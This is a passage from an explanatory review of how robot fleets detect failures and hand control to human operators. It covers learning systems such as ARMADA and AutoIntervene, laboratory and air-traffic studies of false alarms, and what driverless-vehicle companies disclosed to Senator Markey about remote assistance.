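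In the physical test, four ABB YuMi arms pushed small cubes to target positions while two people supervised remotely. Hoque and colleagues ran three trials per method, each with 1,000 pushes across the four arms. Their method again did best, but only by a small margin. They say this is partly because people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. A policy trained on those choices looks uncertain even when either push would work, so uncertainty is a poor sign that it needs help. Their model assumes that people can switch between robots instantly and always understand the situation, so it understates the time and effort handoffs take.

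Later systems use different methods to detect when a robot needs help. Sirius relies on a person watching the robot all the time and gives extra weight to human corrections during retraining. Sirius-Fleet (2024) supervises many robots on many tasks and detects unfamiliar situations automatically. The PATCH comparison tested a clustering method based on Sirius-Fleet, but not the full system. Genie Centurion (2025) uses a vision-language model to detect failures, and a person can then rewind the robot and demonstrate a better continuation.

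### ARMADA, from alarm to retraining

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) combines automatic alarms, a queue for operators and rewinding. The team tested the system on physical Flexiv arms that poured marbles into a bowl, hung a mug on a holder, put a mango in a drawer and folded a towel. For each task, the policy started with 50 human demonstrations.

Suppose the arm drops the mug while trying to hang it. The detector, FLOAT, compares the policy's internal representations of the camera images so far with its representations of the images from every demonstration. It finds the closest demonstration by matching the two sequences of representations over time, and the remaining distance between them is the failure score. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

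The robot then places a request in a queue, and the system gives the oldest request to an idle operator. Before the operator takes control, the arm returns to the position it held when its score was last no more than a fifth of the current value. Somebody puts the mug back where it was, the operator guides the arm with a hand controller, and the episode continues. The researchers add the recorded episode to the original demonstrations and retrain the policy on all of them.

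In this handoff, an operator could guide the arm from another building, but somebody has to be in the room to pick up a mug or gather spilled marbles. Yu and colleagues describe the need for people to restore scenes as a limitation of running many robots.

In each round, the researchers used 30 runs per task to set the threshold and 30 more to test the system and collect data. ARMADA needed more human intervention than Sirius in the first round because of the rewinding. Over three rounds, with retraining after the first and second, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 points with Sirius. The paper's claim of a more than twofold reduction compares the sizes of these two falls and doesn't mean that people intervened half as often. Similarly, the reported "more than fourfold" increase in success means that ARMADA's average gain, 25.9 points, was over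 four times the gain with Sirius.

The intervention rate also omits the time a Sirius supervisor spends watching a robot that needs no help. ARMADA could therefore save more human time than the rates indicate, depending on how long people spend restoring scenes. Some of the improvement comes from rewinding rather than from the alarms, since success rose noticeably less when the researchers removed rewinding.

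In a comparison of detectors, FLOAT raised false alarms in about 9% of successful marble-pouring runs and 18% of successful mug-hanging runs. It detected 98% of the failures in marble-pouring and 78% in mug-hanging. Some false alarms came when the arm took unusually long to grasp the mug but eventually succeeded. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% across the four tasks, where accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. In the comparison, FLOAT's accuracy was 95% on marble-pouring and 80% on mug-hanging. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to only 93.7%, so the two sets of results probably come from different runs.

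After retraining, the policy still sometimes misjudged how the mug was rotated or how deeply the gripper held a cup. Corrections to its movements couldn't fix these perception errors, so robots would probably keep calling for help with them however much data the operators supplied.

In another test, three robots folded towels at the same time in different scenes. In 20-minute rounds, this setup generated more than twice as much human intervention time as a single robot did. Yu and colleagues treat this as a benefit, because a busy operator produces more training data, whereas the earlier queueing calculations counted intervention time only as workload.

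### AutoIntervene and the return of control

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates the handoff between the policy and the operator in both directions. The operator controls two physical AgileX PiPER-X arms by moving a matching pair by hand. While the policy is in control, the matching pair copies the robot's movements, so the operator can take over without first lining up the two pairs.

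The monitor keeps a memory of successful runs. Each entry pairs the camera images from one moment with the next 40 recorded actions. Five times a second, the monitor finds the moments most similar to the present one and compares the policy's planned actions with the actions recorded for those moments. It passes control to the operator if the images are too unfamiliar or the plan is too different in two checks in a row.

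A towel can look similar at two stages of folding that require different movements, so while the policy is in control, the monitor searches only a short stretch ahead in the best-matching runs. When the operator has control, the monitor searches the whole memory, because the operator may have finished part of the task. The policy keeps making plans in the background. Checks run 30 times a second, and the policy regains control after two acceptable plans in a row.

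The thresholds come from six successful demonstrations held back from training. While the policy is in control, each of the two thresholds rejects about 5% of the moments in these demonstrations. That rate is per check, not per episode. To regain control, the policy has to meet stricter thresholds, each of which rejects about 30% of the moments, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

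Tang and Zhi tested two rounds of retraining on seven two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box and closing its lid. In each round, they kept the operator's corrections from five successful runs per task. They then tested each policy in 25 runs per task without human help. The table's last column is calculated from their averages.

| Training data | Average success | Added human control time per task | Points gained per 100 seconds |
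|---|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s | 5 |
| Corrections when the operator chose to intervene | 68.6% | 180 s | 21 |
| Corrections when AutoIntervene called the operator | 80.0% | 123 s | 40 |

Automatic handoffs gave better results than manual ones on five of the seven tasks, and manual handoffs did slightly better on the other two. On one task, packing a towel in a box, the automatic system used more of the operator's time (112 seconds against 83), but the resulting policy succeeded in 84% of runs, compared with 60% for manual handoffs. On two longer tasks, three rounds of automatic handoffs raised success from 28% to 88% on one and from 8% to 48% on the other.

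The times in the table include only the seconds when a person controlled the arms. An operator also has to stay near the controls between calls, and in the manual condition somebody has to watch the whole run. A company would also pay for that time, unless the operator could serve other robots while waiting.

### What ten normal runs can show

Tang and Zhi also tested the handoff while the arms opened the lid of a box. For each monitor, they ran ten trials in which they had moved the box by 5 cm and ten normal trials in which the robot needed no help. AutoIntervene correctly called the operator and correctly returned control in all ten disturbed trials. It raised no false alarms in the normal trials.

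Two older methods, LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger, interrupted eight and nine of the ten normal trials, respectively. RND-DAgger uses the same novelty threshold to give the operator control and to return it to the policy, so control could go back to the operator as soon as the policy regained it. LazyDAgger never returned control to the policy, because the policy's plans continued to differ from the operator's movements.

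Zero false alarms in ten trials is a clear improvement on eight or nine, but it is weak evidence that the true rate is close to zero. If a monitor interrupts a share f of normal runs, the probability that ten independent runs all pass without an alarm is (1 − f)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

so the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. A monitor with a rate of 5% would pass such a test 60% of the time.

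In the earlier example of 100 arms, 2,700 episodes an hour would succeed without help. A false-alarm rate between zero and 26% would mean between zero and about 700 needless calls an hour. At one minute per call, 700 calls would keep nearly 12 operators busy. The test also covered only one policy and one step of one task.

### What a needless handoff can teach

When an operator takes over an attempt that was going well, the recording still shows a correct way to continue. This example may help the policy next time if the situation was unusual, even if the policy would have managed this time, but it adds little if the situation was familiar.

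Extra operator control could even do some harm. Tang and Zhi argue that operators who choose when to intervene often keep control for too long after fixing a problem. The extra seconds demonstrate actions the robot can already perform, and they take up space in the training data that could have gone to corrections. This might explain why automatic handoffs produced better policies with less data. But the two methods also started their interventions at different moments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra seconds.

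The full demonstrations in the same experiment give a rough idea of how much a needless handoff improves the policy, because they consist largely of situations where nothing has gone wrong. They raised success by about 5 points per 100 seconds of human control, compared with 40 points for AutoIntervene's corrections. By that estimate, a needless ten-second handoff improves the policy about as much as 1.4 seconds of useful correction. The true figure could be higher or lower, since full demonstrations also include difficult steps and each extra second of data tends to help less than the one before.

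Hoque and colleagues came closer to a direct test in simulation, where they included a comparison method that assigned people to robots at random but used about as much human time as the best method. Random assignment had a lower return on human effort, which suggests that it matters which robot gets help. But it also left stuck robots waiting longer for a reset, so the lower return reflects lost work as well as less useful training data.

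An early alarm can also reduce the data available for correcting the policy. In the barrier-certificate experiment, Cao and colleagues used the recorded movements to correct the policy's commands, and each recording ended when the alarm sounded. The corrected policy completed 101 of the 180 faulty runs with the low early threshold and 112 with the constant threshold, which gave later alarms and longer recordings. On the bowl task with two of the rotated-command faults, it succeeded in one of 20 runs with the early alarms and 16 of 20 with the later ones. The lower threshold had prevented more exits from the workspace, so the better setting depends on whether the immediate priority is safety or learning.

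None of these trials compared the training value of needless handoffs with their drawbacks. Researchers could label each handoff as needed or needless by replaying the moment in a simulator, then train one policy with the needless recordings and one without them. They would also have to measure the operator's time, the robot's lost output, and any effect of repeated false alarms on the operator's fatigue or trust. The balance would probably change as the policy improved. A new policy has much to learn from almost any correction, and the whole fleet can share the benefit. Once the policy rarely fails, it learns less from each needless handoff, but the handoff takes just as much of the operator's time.

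## Experiments with human operators: how people respond to frequent false alarms

The queueing calculations assumed that a call takes an operator one minute on average, regardless of how many earlier calls were false, and that the operator always answers correctly. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions. In one laboratory study, people took four times as long to respond to true alarms when many of the other alarms were false. Air traffic controllers who received many false alerts did not respond more slowly, but they were already watching the aircraft when the alerts sounded. The operator of a large robot fleet, by contrast, usually sees a robot only after it has called.

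### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. An operator who checks every robot the monitor flags is complying with it, and one who pays no attention to the other robots is relying on it.

Compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of episodes without an alarm that succeed. In the earlier example of 1,000 cup episodes, 64% of alarms are true, and 98% of episodes without an alarm succeed. If the false-alarm rate doubles to 10%, only 47% of alarms are true, but 98% of episodes without an alarm still succeed. A rational operator would check the alarms more carefully and otherwise work as before.

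People can comply with warnings too much as well as too little. In Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, students did a sorting task that resembled controlling a production line, with a warning indicator to help them. They took some account of how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to uninformative ones until the end of the experiment.

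### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses only reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them.

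The students worked in four groups of eight. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. For a third group, the alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials that had no failure. For the last group, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
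|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time to failures, all trials | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity (ability to tell failures from normal trials) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The students who got many false alarms were slower and less accurate than those with no alarm. They still paid attention to the alarm, since they reported a failure after 93% of the true alarms. They apparently checked the gauge before answering, but still wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms.

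False alarms also reduced reliance. The students in this group tracked worse than those with the perfect alarm, even in trials where nothing failed and no alarm sounded. Silence always meant for them that the gauge was fine, so they could have given the joystick their full attention until the alarm sounded. The reported test statistic implies a difference of about 1.9 standard deviations, but with eight people per group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3. Misses reduced reliance too, but had no measurable effect on how quickly people responded when the alarm did sound.

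Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more harm because they are more noticeable than misses, so people stop trusting the alarm altogether. The interruptions may also have disturbed the tracking, since the group with many false alarms heard 72 alarms and the group with many misses heard only eight. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Eye tracking in simulated drone flights supports the idea that people keep checking. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports that frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

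### "Cry wolf" in air traffic control

Researchers call it a "cry wolf" effect when frequent false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond to them late. The students' slow responses are a mild form of it. The main evidence against the effect comes from professionals at work.

Air traffic control software alerts controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks surrounding 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They classed 47% of the alerts as false, close to the 44% in the student experiment. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond late. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

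That last finding probably explains much of the result. Controllers who have already seen a conflict don't need the alert, so its false-alarm rate hardly matters to them. The comparison also covers only five facilities, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

Other field studies show how common false alerts can be but are less useful for testing how people respond to them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they might have counted true alerts that controllers ignored as nuisances, which would hide a cry-wolf effect.

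In an extreme case, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false. A system covering West African upper airspace produced these alerts over 11 months. A controller there would see a true alert once every five or six months, but two true alerts are far too few to show whether people still respond well.

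### Watching several vehicles

Even without false alarms, operators sometimes intervene when they shouldn't. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch videos from three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles at a time. The participants only had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and pass it to another operator. Each vehicle displayed the reason for a stop and a timer, and normally added an amber border after ten seconds.

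Participants intervened in 92% of cases where a vehicle requested help and in 6% of cases where it didn't. The study wasn't designed to test false requests, so the 92% rate may not hold for a system that often requests help unnecessarily.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, and those vehicles stood still for an average of 45 seconds. People also intervened more without the amber border, which Bogg and Birrell think reassured them that the vehicle had registered the delay. But the researchers left the border out only for the last event of one vehicle in each trial, so tiredness or the time spent watching could also have contributed.

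In the same way, people could step in unnecessarily when a robot pauses to let an obstruction clear. A message such as "waiting for a hand to move" might prevent some of these interventions.

Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) notes that earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can watch range from two to 12, largely because most studies combined watching vehicles with helping them. Their own study separated the two tasks, and Coventry University describes five vehicles as a workable number. Operators found timely messages from the vehicles useful, but too many messages distracted them.

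One person can supervise much larger groups when the robots rarely need individual attention. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without undue workload. This result doesn't mean one person could rescue 100 robot arms that each need help every few minutes.

### Helping several vehicles at once

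Helping a robot is harder than watching it. In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 people guided simulated vehicles through road works and had two minutes to resolve simultaneous requests from one to four vehicles. In some trials they chose from paths the vehicle suggested, and in others they placed waypoints or drew the path with a mouse.

As the number of requests rose, participants left more of them unresolved, and stopped vehicles waited longer for attention. Participants rated their workload at 5.5 out of 20 with one request, 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. They were less satisfied with two requests than with one, which shows as a higher score because lower scores are better on this scale.

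Averaged over the distance travelled, the vehicles' deviation from the middle of the lane was only about 25% higher with four requests than with one. The total deviation was about four times as high, but there were also four times as many vehicles. So the difficulty mostly resulted in waiting and missed requests rather than much worse steering.

The method of control mattered almost as much as the number of vehicles. Average workload was 6.1 when participants chose a suggested path and 9.7 when they drew one. Drawing also led to the most unresolved requests, especially with four vehicles. At the standard zoom level, a vehicle needed at least three chosen paths to get through the road works, compared with ten drawn ones. A fleet manager could therefore gain about as much from improving the interface as from giving each operator fewer robots.

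These results probably overstate how well operators would perform in practice, because the simulation had no connection delay and the vehicles handled their own speed and collision avoidance. But the participants were novices, and trained operators might do better.

### How long it takes to understand the scene

An operator who takes a call first needs what psychologists call situation awareness, which means seeing what is there, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands* cites earlier studies in which drivers in automated cars took 3 to 20 seconds to respond. Simple perception takes less time than more complex tasks.

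A remote operator is likely to need longer. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness*, a review of remote vehicle operation, such operators know little about the situation beforehand and depend on second-hand information from the scene. Newcastle University (2024) reports that distraction and multitasking significantly slowed remote drivers' responses and impaired their decisions. Yet remote help is economical because operators can do other work between calls.

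In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people understood a scene less well when they also had a rear-view video. In a separate experiment, people who viewed 360-degree videos through a headset made faster and more accurate decisions than those who watched on a screen.

These seconds affect how many operators are needed. If operators of the 100 robot arms needed 20 seconds to understand each scene, on top of the assumed minute of handling, the offered load would rise from 6.25 to 8.3, and eight operators could no longer keep up with 375 alarms an hour. Three extra seconds would raise the load only to about 6.6.

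### Choosing whom to call

Operators also differ, and someone beside a robot can do things that a remote operator can't. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) describes ARFA, a method that assigns each failure to an operator. ARFA estimates each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, and updates these estimates after each failure based on whether the operator solved it in time.

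When a new failure occurs, ARFA calculates a score for each operator and calls the one with the highest:

score = Λ × (R − C)

Λ (lambda) measures how well the operator's abilities match the demands of the failure. C is the operator's share of all the time spent on failures so far, which prevents the fastest person from getting every call. R depends on the failure's urgency u, from 0 to 1, and on the operator's past speed:

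R = u × (1 + τ) / (1 + u)

where τ is 1 minus the operator's average time divided by a time limit.

Suppose the limit is 100 seconds, the local operator takes 30 seconds on average and the remote operator takes 65. For a failure with u = 1, R is 0.85 for the local operator and 0.675 for the remote one. If the local operator has done 60% of the work so far and both are equally suitable (Λ = 1), the local operator scores 0.25 and the remote operator 0.275, so the call goes to the remote operator, who is slower but has done less of the work.

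When a failure isn't urgent, the published formula can favour the less able operator. R can then be smaller than C, which makes the score negative, and a lower Λ brings it closer to zero. Suppose an object is too big for the gripper, u is 0.2 and the two operators have shared the work equally. The local operator, with full marks on all three abilities, scores −0.22. The remote operator, with full marks on two and zero on physical ability, scores −0.18 and is called, even though only someone on site can move the object.

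Genua and colleagues tested ARFA with simulated operators and with people. In the simulation, one remote and one local operator dealt with 100 failures in each of 20 runs. Compared with choosing an operator at random, ARFA raised the share of failures solved in time from 78% to 95%.

The user study had 20 participants working in pairs. A robot nursing assistant collected medicines from shelves, and the researchers staged failures such as a missed grasp or a hidden package. In each pair, one participant worked remotely using a screen, and the other stood near the robot and wore an augmented-reality headset. Each pair first spent 20 minutes working on failures so that ARFA could learn their abilities.

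| | Random choice | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Total time the robot spent waiting for failures to be solved | 313 s | 258 s |
| Time to complete the whole task | 633 s | 572 s |
| Failures solved in time | 69% | 85% |
| Difference between the two operators' recovery times | 132 s | 34 s |

Random choice is a weak baseline because it ignores who can reach the robot. A simple rule that sent all physical problems to the local operator might achieve part of the same gain. Every failure was real, so the study doesn't show how ARFA would respond to false alarms. An operator who quickly dismissed many false alarms could look unusually capable, because ARFA rewards speed.

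### What a call costs the task left behind

Between calls, participants in the ARFA study solved 1.38 small Sudoku puzzles a minute with random choice and 1.37 with ARFA, so the faster recoveries didn't measurably slow their puzzle solving. But the study had no comparison group that solved puzzles without interruption, so it doesn't show how much a call disrupts other work.

Experiments give conflicting results on whether false alarms harm people's other work. In the joystick experiment, false alarms made students worse at tracking, even between alarms. But in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots complied with alerts less as false ones became more common, and their performance on the other task improved. People can evidently protect their other work by paying less attention to alarms, at the risk of missing a true one.

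In a robot fleet, an operator who answers a false alarm may have to stop partway through teleoperating another robot. That robot then sits idle, and the operator has to work out its situation again afterwards. The experiments above don't measure the effect of these interruptions separately. A direct test would interrupt some operators at random moments and compare how long they and uninterrupted operators take to finish.

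### From cockpits and laboratories to robot fleets

People take longer to deal with an alarm when they expect it to be false, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to fleet operators. The share of false alarms operators face would be similar to the students' or larger. In the example of 100 arms, it was 36%, or 86% with the better policy. The students' delay of a second or so came from reading one gauge, and checking a robot through several cameras could cause a longer delay.

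The controllers' tolerance of false alerts is harder to apply to fleets, because it seems to depend on watching the traffic continuously. A safety driver in a test vehicle watches the road similarly, but an operator who sees only one of 12 robots at a time doesn't have that continuous view.

The laboratory results on misses may not apply to a large fleet either. The students caught about 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, because the gauge was always in front of them. In a large fleet, a missed failure may go unnoticed until the episode times out or something breaks. So the students' results don't justify accepting more misses to avoid false alarms in a fleet that nobody is watching.

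The students also learned after every trial whether their answer was right, from a screen that flashed green or red, and half of the trials contained a failure. Fleet operators may rarely see true failures and may never learn how an episode they interrupted would have ended. They also work for months rather than an hour, so they have time to learn which alarms matter, but also to become careless.

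### How operators change the detection rate

The detection rate d describes the monitor alone. If people act correctly on a share c of the true alarms and notice a share m of the failures that the monitor misses, the monitor and operators together catch a share

D = d × c + (1 − d) × m

of all failures. The students with many false alarms had d = 1 and c = 0.93, so D was 93%. Those with many misses had d = 0.2, c = 1 and m = 0.95, which gives 96%. By watching the gauge themselves, they made up for an alarm that missed four failures out of five.

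In a fleet where operators see only the robots that call, m is close to zero, so D is just d × c. The table applies this to the 1,000 cup episodes, in which the monitor raises 80 true and 45 false alarms. The second row uses the students' response rates, and the third uses invented values for a careless operator.

| Operator | True alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Failures caught, of 100 | Good episodes interfered with, of 900 |
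|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every alarm | 100% | 100% | 80 | 45 |
| Checks each alarm | 93% | 35% | 74 | 16 |
| Dismisses many after a glance | 60% | 10% | 48 | 4 or 5 |

With checking, operators miss six detected failures but avoid 29 needless interventions. That could be worthwhile if intervening means a reset, but not if a missed failure can injure somebody. The robots still wait for an operator during all 45 false alarms, so checking doesn't save that time.

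The careless operator lowers the detection rate from 80% to 48%, but the monitor's own statistics stay the same, so a company that logs only alarms would not notice the change. It also has to record what operators decided and whether they were right, because even a quick answer can be wrong, as when a remote assistant misjudged a situation involving a school bus.

If a robot can't hold still while it waits, the operator has to respond within a time limit. Suppose the limit is 15 seconds and response times are spread evenly between 3 and 20 seconds. About 71% of responses are then in time, and the detection rate for operators who check each alarm falls from 74% to 53%. If distraction adds five seconds to every response, only 41% are in time and the rate drops to 31%. Any time an alarm spends in a queue also counts towards the 15 seconds. An alarm that sounded ten seconds earlier would bring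 the rate back to 74%, even with distracted operators, if one was free to answer at once.

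## Deployed fleets: what companies disclose about requests for human help

The workload calculations depend on how often robots call for help and how long each call takes, and companies with robots in daily use rarely publish either number. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often their vehicles request remote help. All seven declined to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office. Waymo disclosed how many assistants it has on duty, but its figures are consistent with either one answered request every two miles or one every 50 miles. For delivery, warehouse and laundry robots, the available figures are mostly the companies' own claims.

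### Seven refusals

The seven companies were Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and six developers of passenger vehicles: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Markey also asked what share of requests lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request human help. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility replied that its numbers change quickly and that companies don't count requests in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. Tesla did not answer, citing trade secrets. Waymo wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and that the rate per mile has fallen. But it treats the rate as a trade secret and says the raw number doesn't matter for judging how well the cars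 drive.

Motional published a proportion instead. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle, and by March 2026 the share was about 6%. These percentages alone don't show whether interactions per mile rose or fell. Suppose there were 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. By March 2026, the total would be about 11 if the other ten had stayed constant, or 1,500 if the 90 had. Motional attributes the smaller share to better lane changes and avoidance, which makes a fall much more likely.

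Markey has since asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time. Each week, its 3,000 vehicles drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides.

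That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or 42.3 million seconds. Spread over four million miles, that is at most about 11 seconds of on-duty time per mile, or 106 seconds per ride.

Neither figure is a request rate. The 43 cars per assistant include cars that are parked or charging. Assuming the cars on the road average 15 to 20 mph, about 1,200 to 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per assistant. The 11 seconds include time assistants spend waiting for the next request and doing work that has little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean or arranging a tow after a collision.

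The published figures are consistent with a wide range of request rates. If the assistants are busy half the time and each answered request takes ten seconds, they answer one request for every 1.9 miles driven. If they are busy a tenth of the time and each request takes a minute, they answer one every 57 miles.

The cars send more requests than the assistants answer. Waymo says the cars resolve the "vast majority" themselves before an answer arrives, but it doesn't give a percentage. If they resolved 80% this way and those requests took no staff time, the cars would send a request every 0.4 miles in the first case and every 11 miles in the second.

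An average also hides bursts of requests, such as those during the San Francisco blackout in December 2025. The figures date from February 2026, when Waymo served six US cities. By August it was deploying cars in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### When the car no longer needs the answer

A Waymo car asks for help when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed. It stays in control while a human assistant looks at the scene, and it may work out what to do before the assistant replies.

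The car may send such a request without predicting a failure, so the request isn't necessarily a false alarm when the trip continues without help. Suppose a request doesn't delay the car, takes ten seconds of an assistant's time and can prevent a five-minute standstill. If a second of staff time costs the same as a second of car time, requesting help is worthwhile whenever the chance of a standstill exceeds about 3%. Up to about 97% of requests could then be unnecessary without the car sending too many.

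The problem may also have been real when the car requested help. For example, a delivery van might block the lane, then drive off after the car sends a request. The request was a false alarm if only an abandoned trip counts as a failure, but it might have been a true alarm if blocking a lane for 30 seconds counts as one.

Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so these questions must usually settle quickly. If every answer took ten seconds, and 80% of questions settled before then at a constant rate, the average question would last about six seconds, much less than the 30 seconds assumed in the earlier queueing example.

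Requests that the car resolves alone are useful for evaluating a monitor, because the company can see how the car managed without help. It could check how many ended in a long delay or a bad manoeuvre. These requests aren't a random sample, though, because humans end up answering the questions that take longest to settle.

### Cruise's request rate

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, published a request rate in November 2023, after a newspaper reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces the company's answers to CNBC and comments by its chief executive, Kyle Vogt. A car started a remote session every four to five miles, and sessions took up 2 to 4% of driving time. Staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15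 to 20 driverless cars.

Cruise's cars, like Waymo's, often requested help before it was clear they needed it. A spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* gave blocked paths and unidentified objects as examples. Vogt wrote that the cars resolved many sessions before a human looked, and that many others were quick confirmations.

At an assumed average speed of 10 to 15 mph, a car takes 16 to 30 minutes to cover four or five miles. A session would take 2 to 4% of that time, or roughly 19 to 72 seconds. Fifteen to 20 cars would keep one assistant busy 30 to 80% of the time, or less if nobody was looking at the sessions that the cars resolved on their own. Vogt said Cruise deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to handle local bursts of requests. He expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car, as queueing theory predicts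 when the bursts are independent.

Waymo's 70 assistants could, in principle, support a request rate as high as Cruise's, which was one session every four to five miles. At that rate, they would have 42 to 53 seconds of on-duty time per session. Waymo's cars may not request help that often, but the staffing figures don't rule it out.

Cruise's numbers also suggest that estimates based on disengagements may understate workload. Goodall's national estimate assumed one five-minute request every 397 hours, which is 0.02% of driving time. Cruise's sessions took up roughly 100 to 200 times that share. Some of the gap is due to dense city streets and some to sessions that needed no human, but a staffing plan based on disengagements could still provide far too few people.

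### What happens if nobody answers

The letters describe what each company's remote staff can do and, in most cases, what the vehicle does without them. The last column gives the one-way delay in sending data between vehicle and staff. Several of these figures come from the companies' later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff can do | If the connection fails or nobody answers | One-way delay |
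|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Withheld as confidential | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Comes to a controlled stop in a safe position | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state | 200 ms |
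| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car; drive it as a last resort | Not described | Not given |
| Waymo | Give advice, including suggested paths | Finds a place to pull over | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Can pull over by itself | Worst case 333 ms |

Aurora states the requirement most explicitly. A truck's safety should not be affected if a specialist doesn't respond to its request, for whatever reason. A late answer then delays the truck without making it less safe, so the operator doesn't face the kind of 15-second limit discussed earlier. The design works only if the truck can reach a safe place without help. Markey's office points out that the companies assume it can, and that a vehicle might need guidance just when it can't get any.

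When a Motional car meets an ambiguous situation, it typically makes a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, before asking for help, so passengers and the traffic behind may have to wait even if the car could have managed alone. A Waymo car can keep driving while it asks. The same rate of unnecessary requests would therefore cause more delay at Motional, so request rates alone are not enough to compare the delays at the two companies.

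Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows remote driving, which it describes in its letter as a last resort. An operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits the speed to 10 mph. Remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets specially trained US staff prompt a stopped car to move from a fast road's outer lane onto the shoulder, at 2 mph and with fixed steering angles. Waymo doesn't class this as remote driving and, as of February 2026, had never used the tool outside training.

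Zoox can respond to a shortage of assistants by calling in more staff, moving sessions to another centre or putting fewer robotaxis into service. In the example of 100 robot arms with a doubled alarm rate, withdrawing 40 arms would cut the average wait from about three and a half minutes to about 12 seconds, but it would also reduce the number of arms working at any moment from 64 to 52. That would be worse overall for arms that can safely hold a cup while they wait, but possibly better for taxis stopped in traffic.

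The companies also say that their vehicles will reject unsafe advice, but the vehicles' own checks don't catch every human mistake. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

### Transmission delay and the time to an answer

Markey's office treats variation in transmission delays as a safety concern and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo replies that its assistants don't drive, and that its requests for help are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time.

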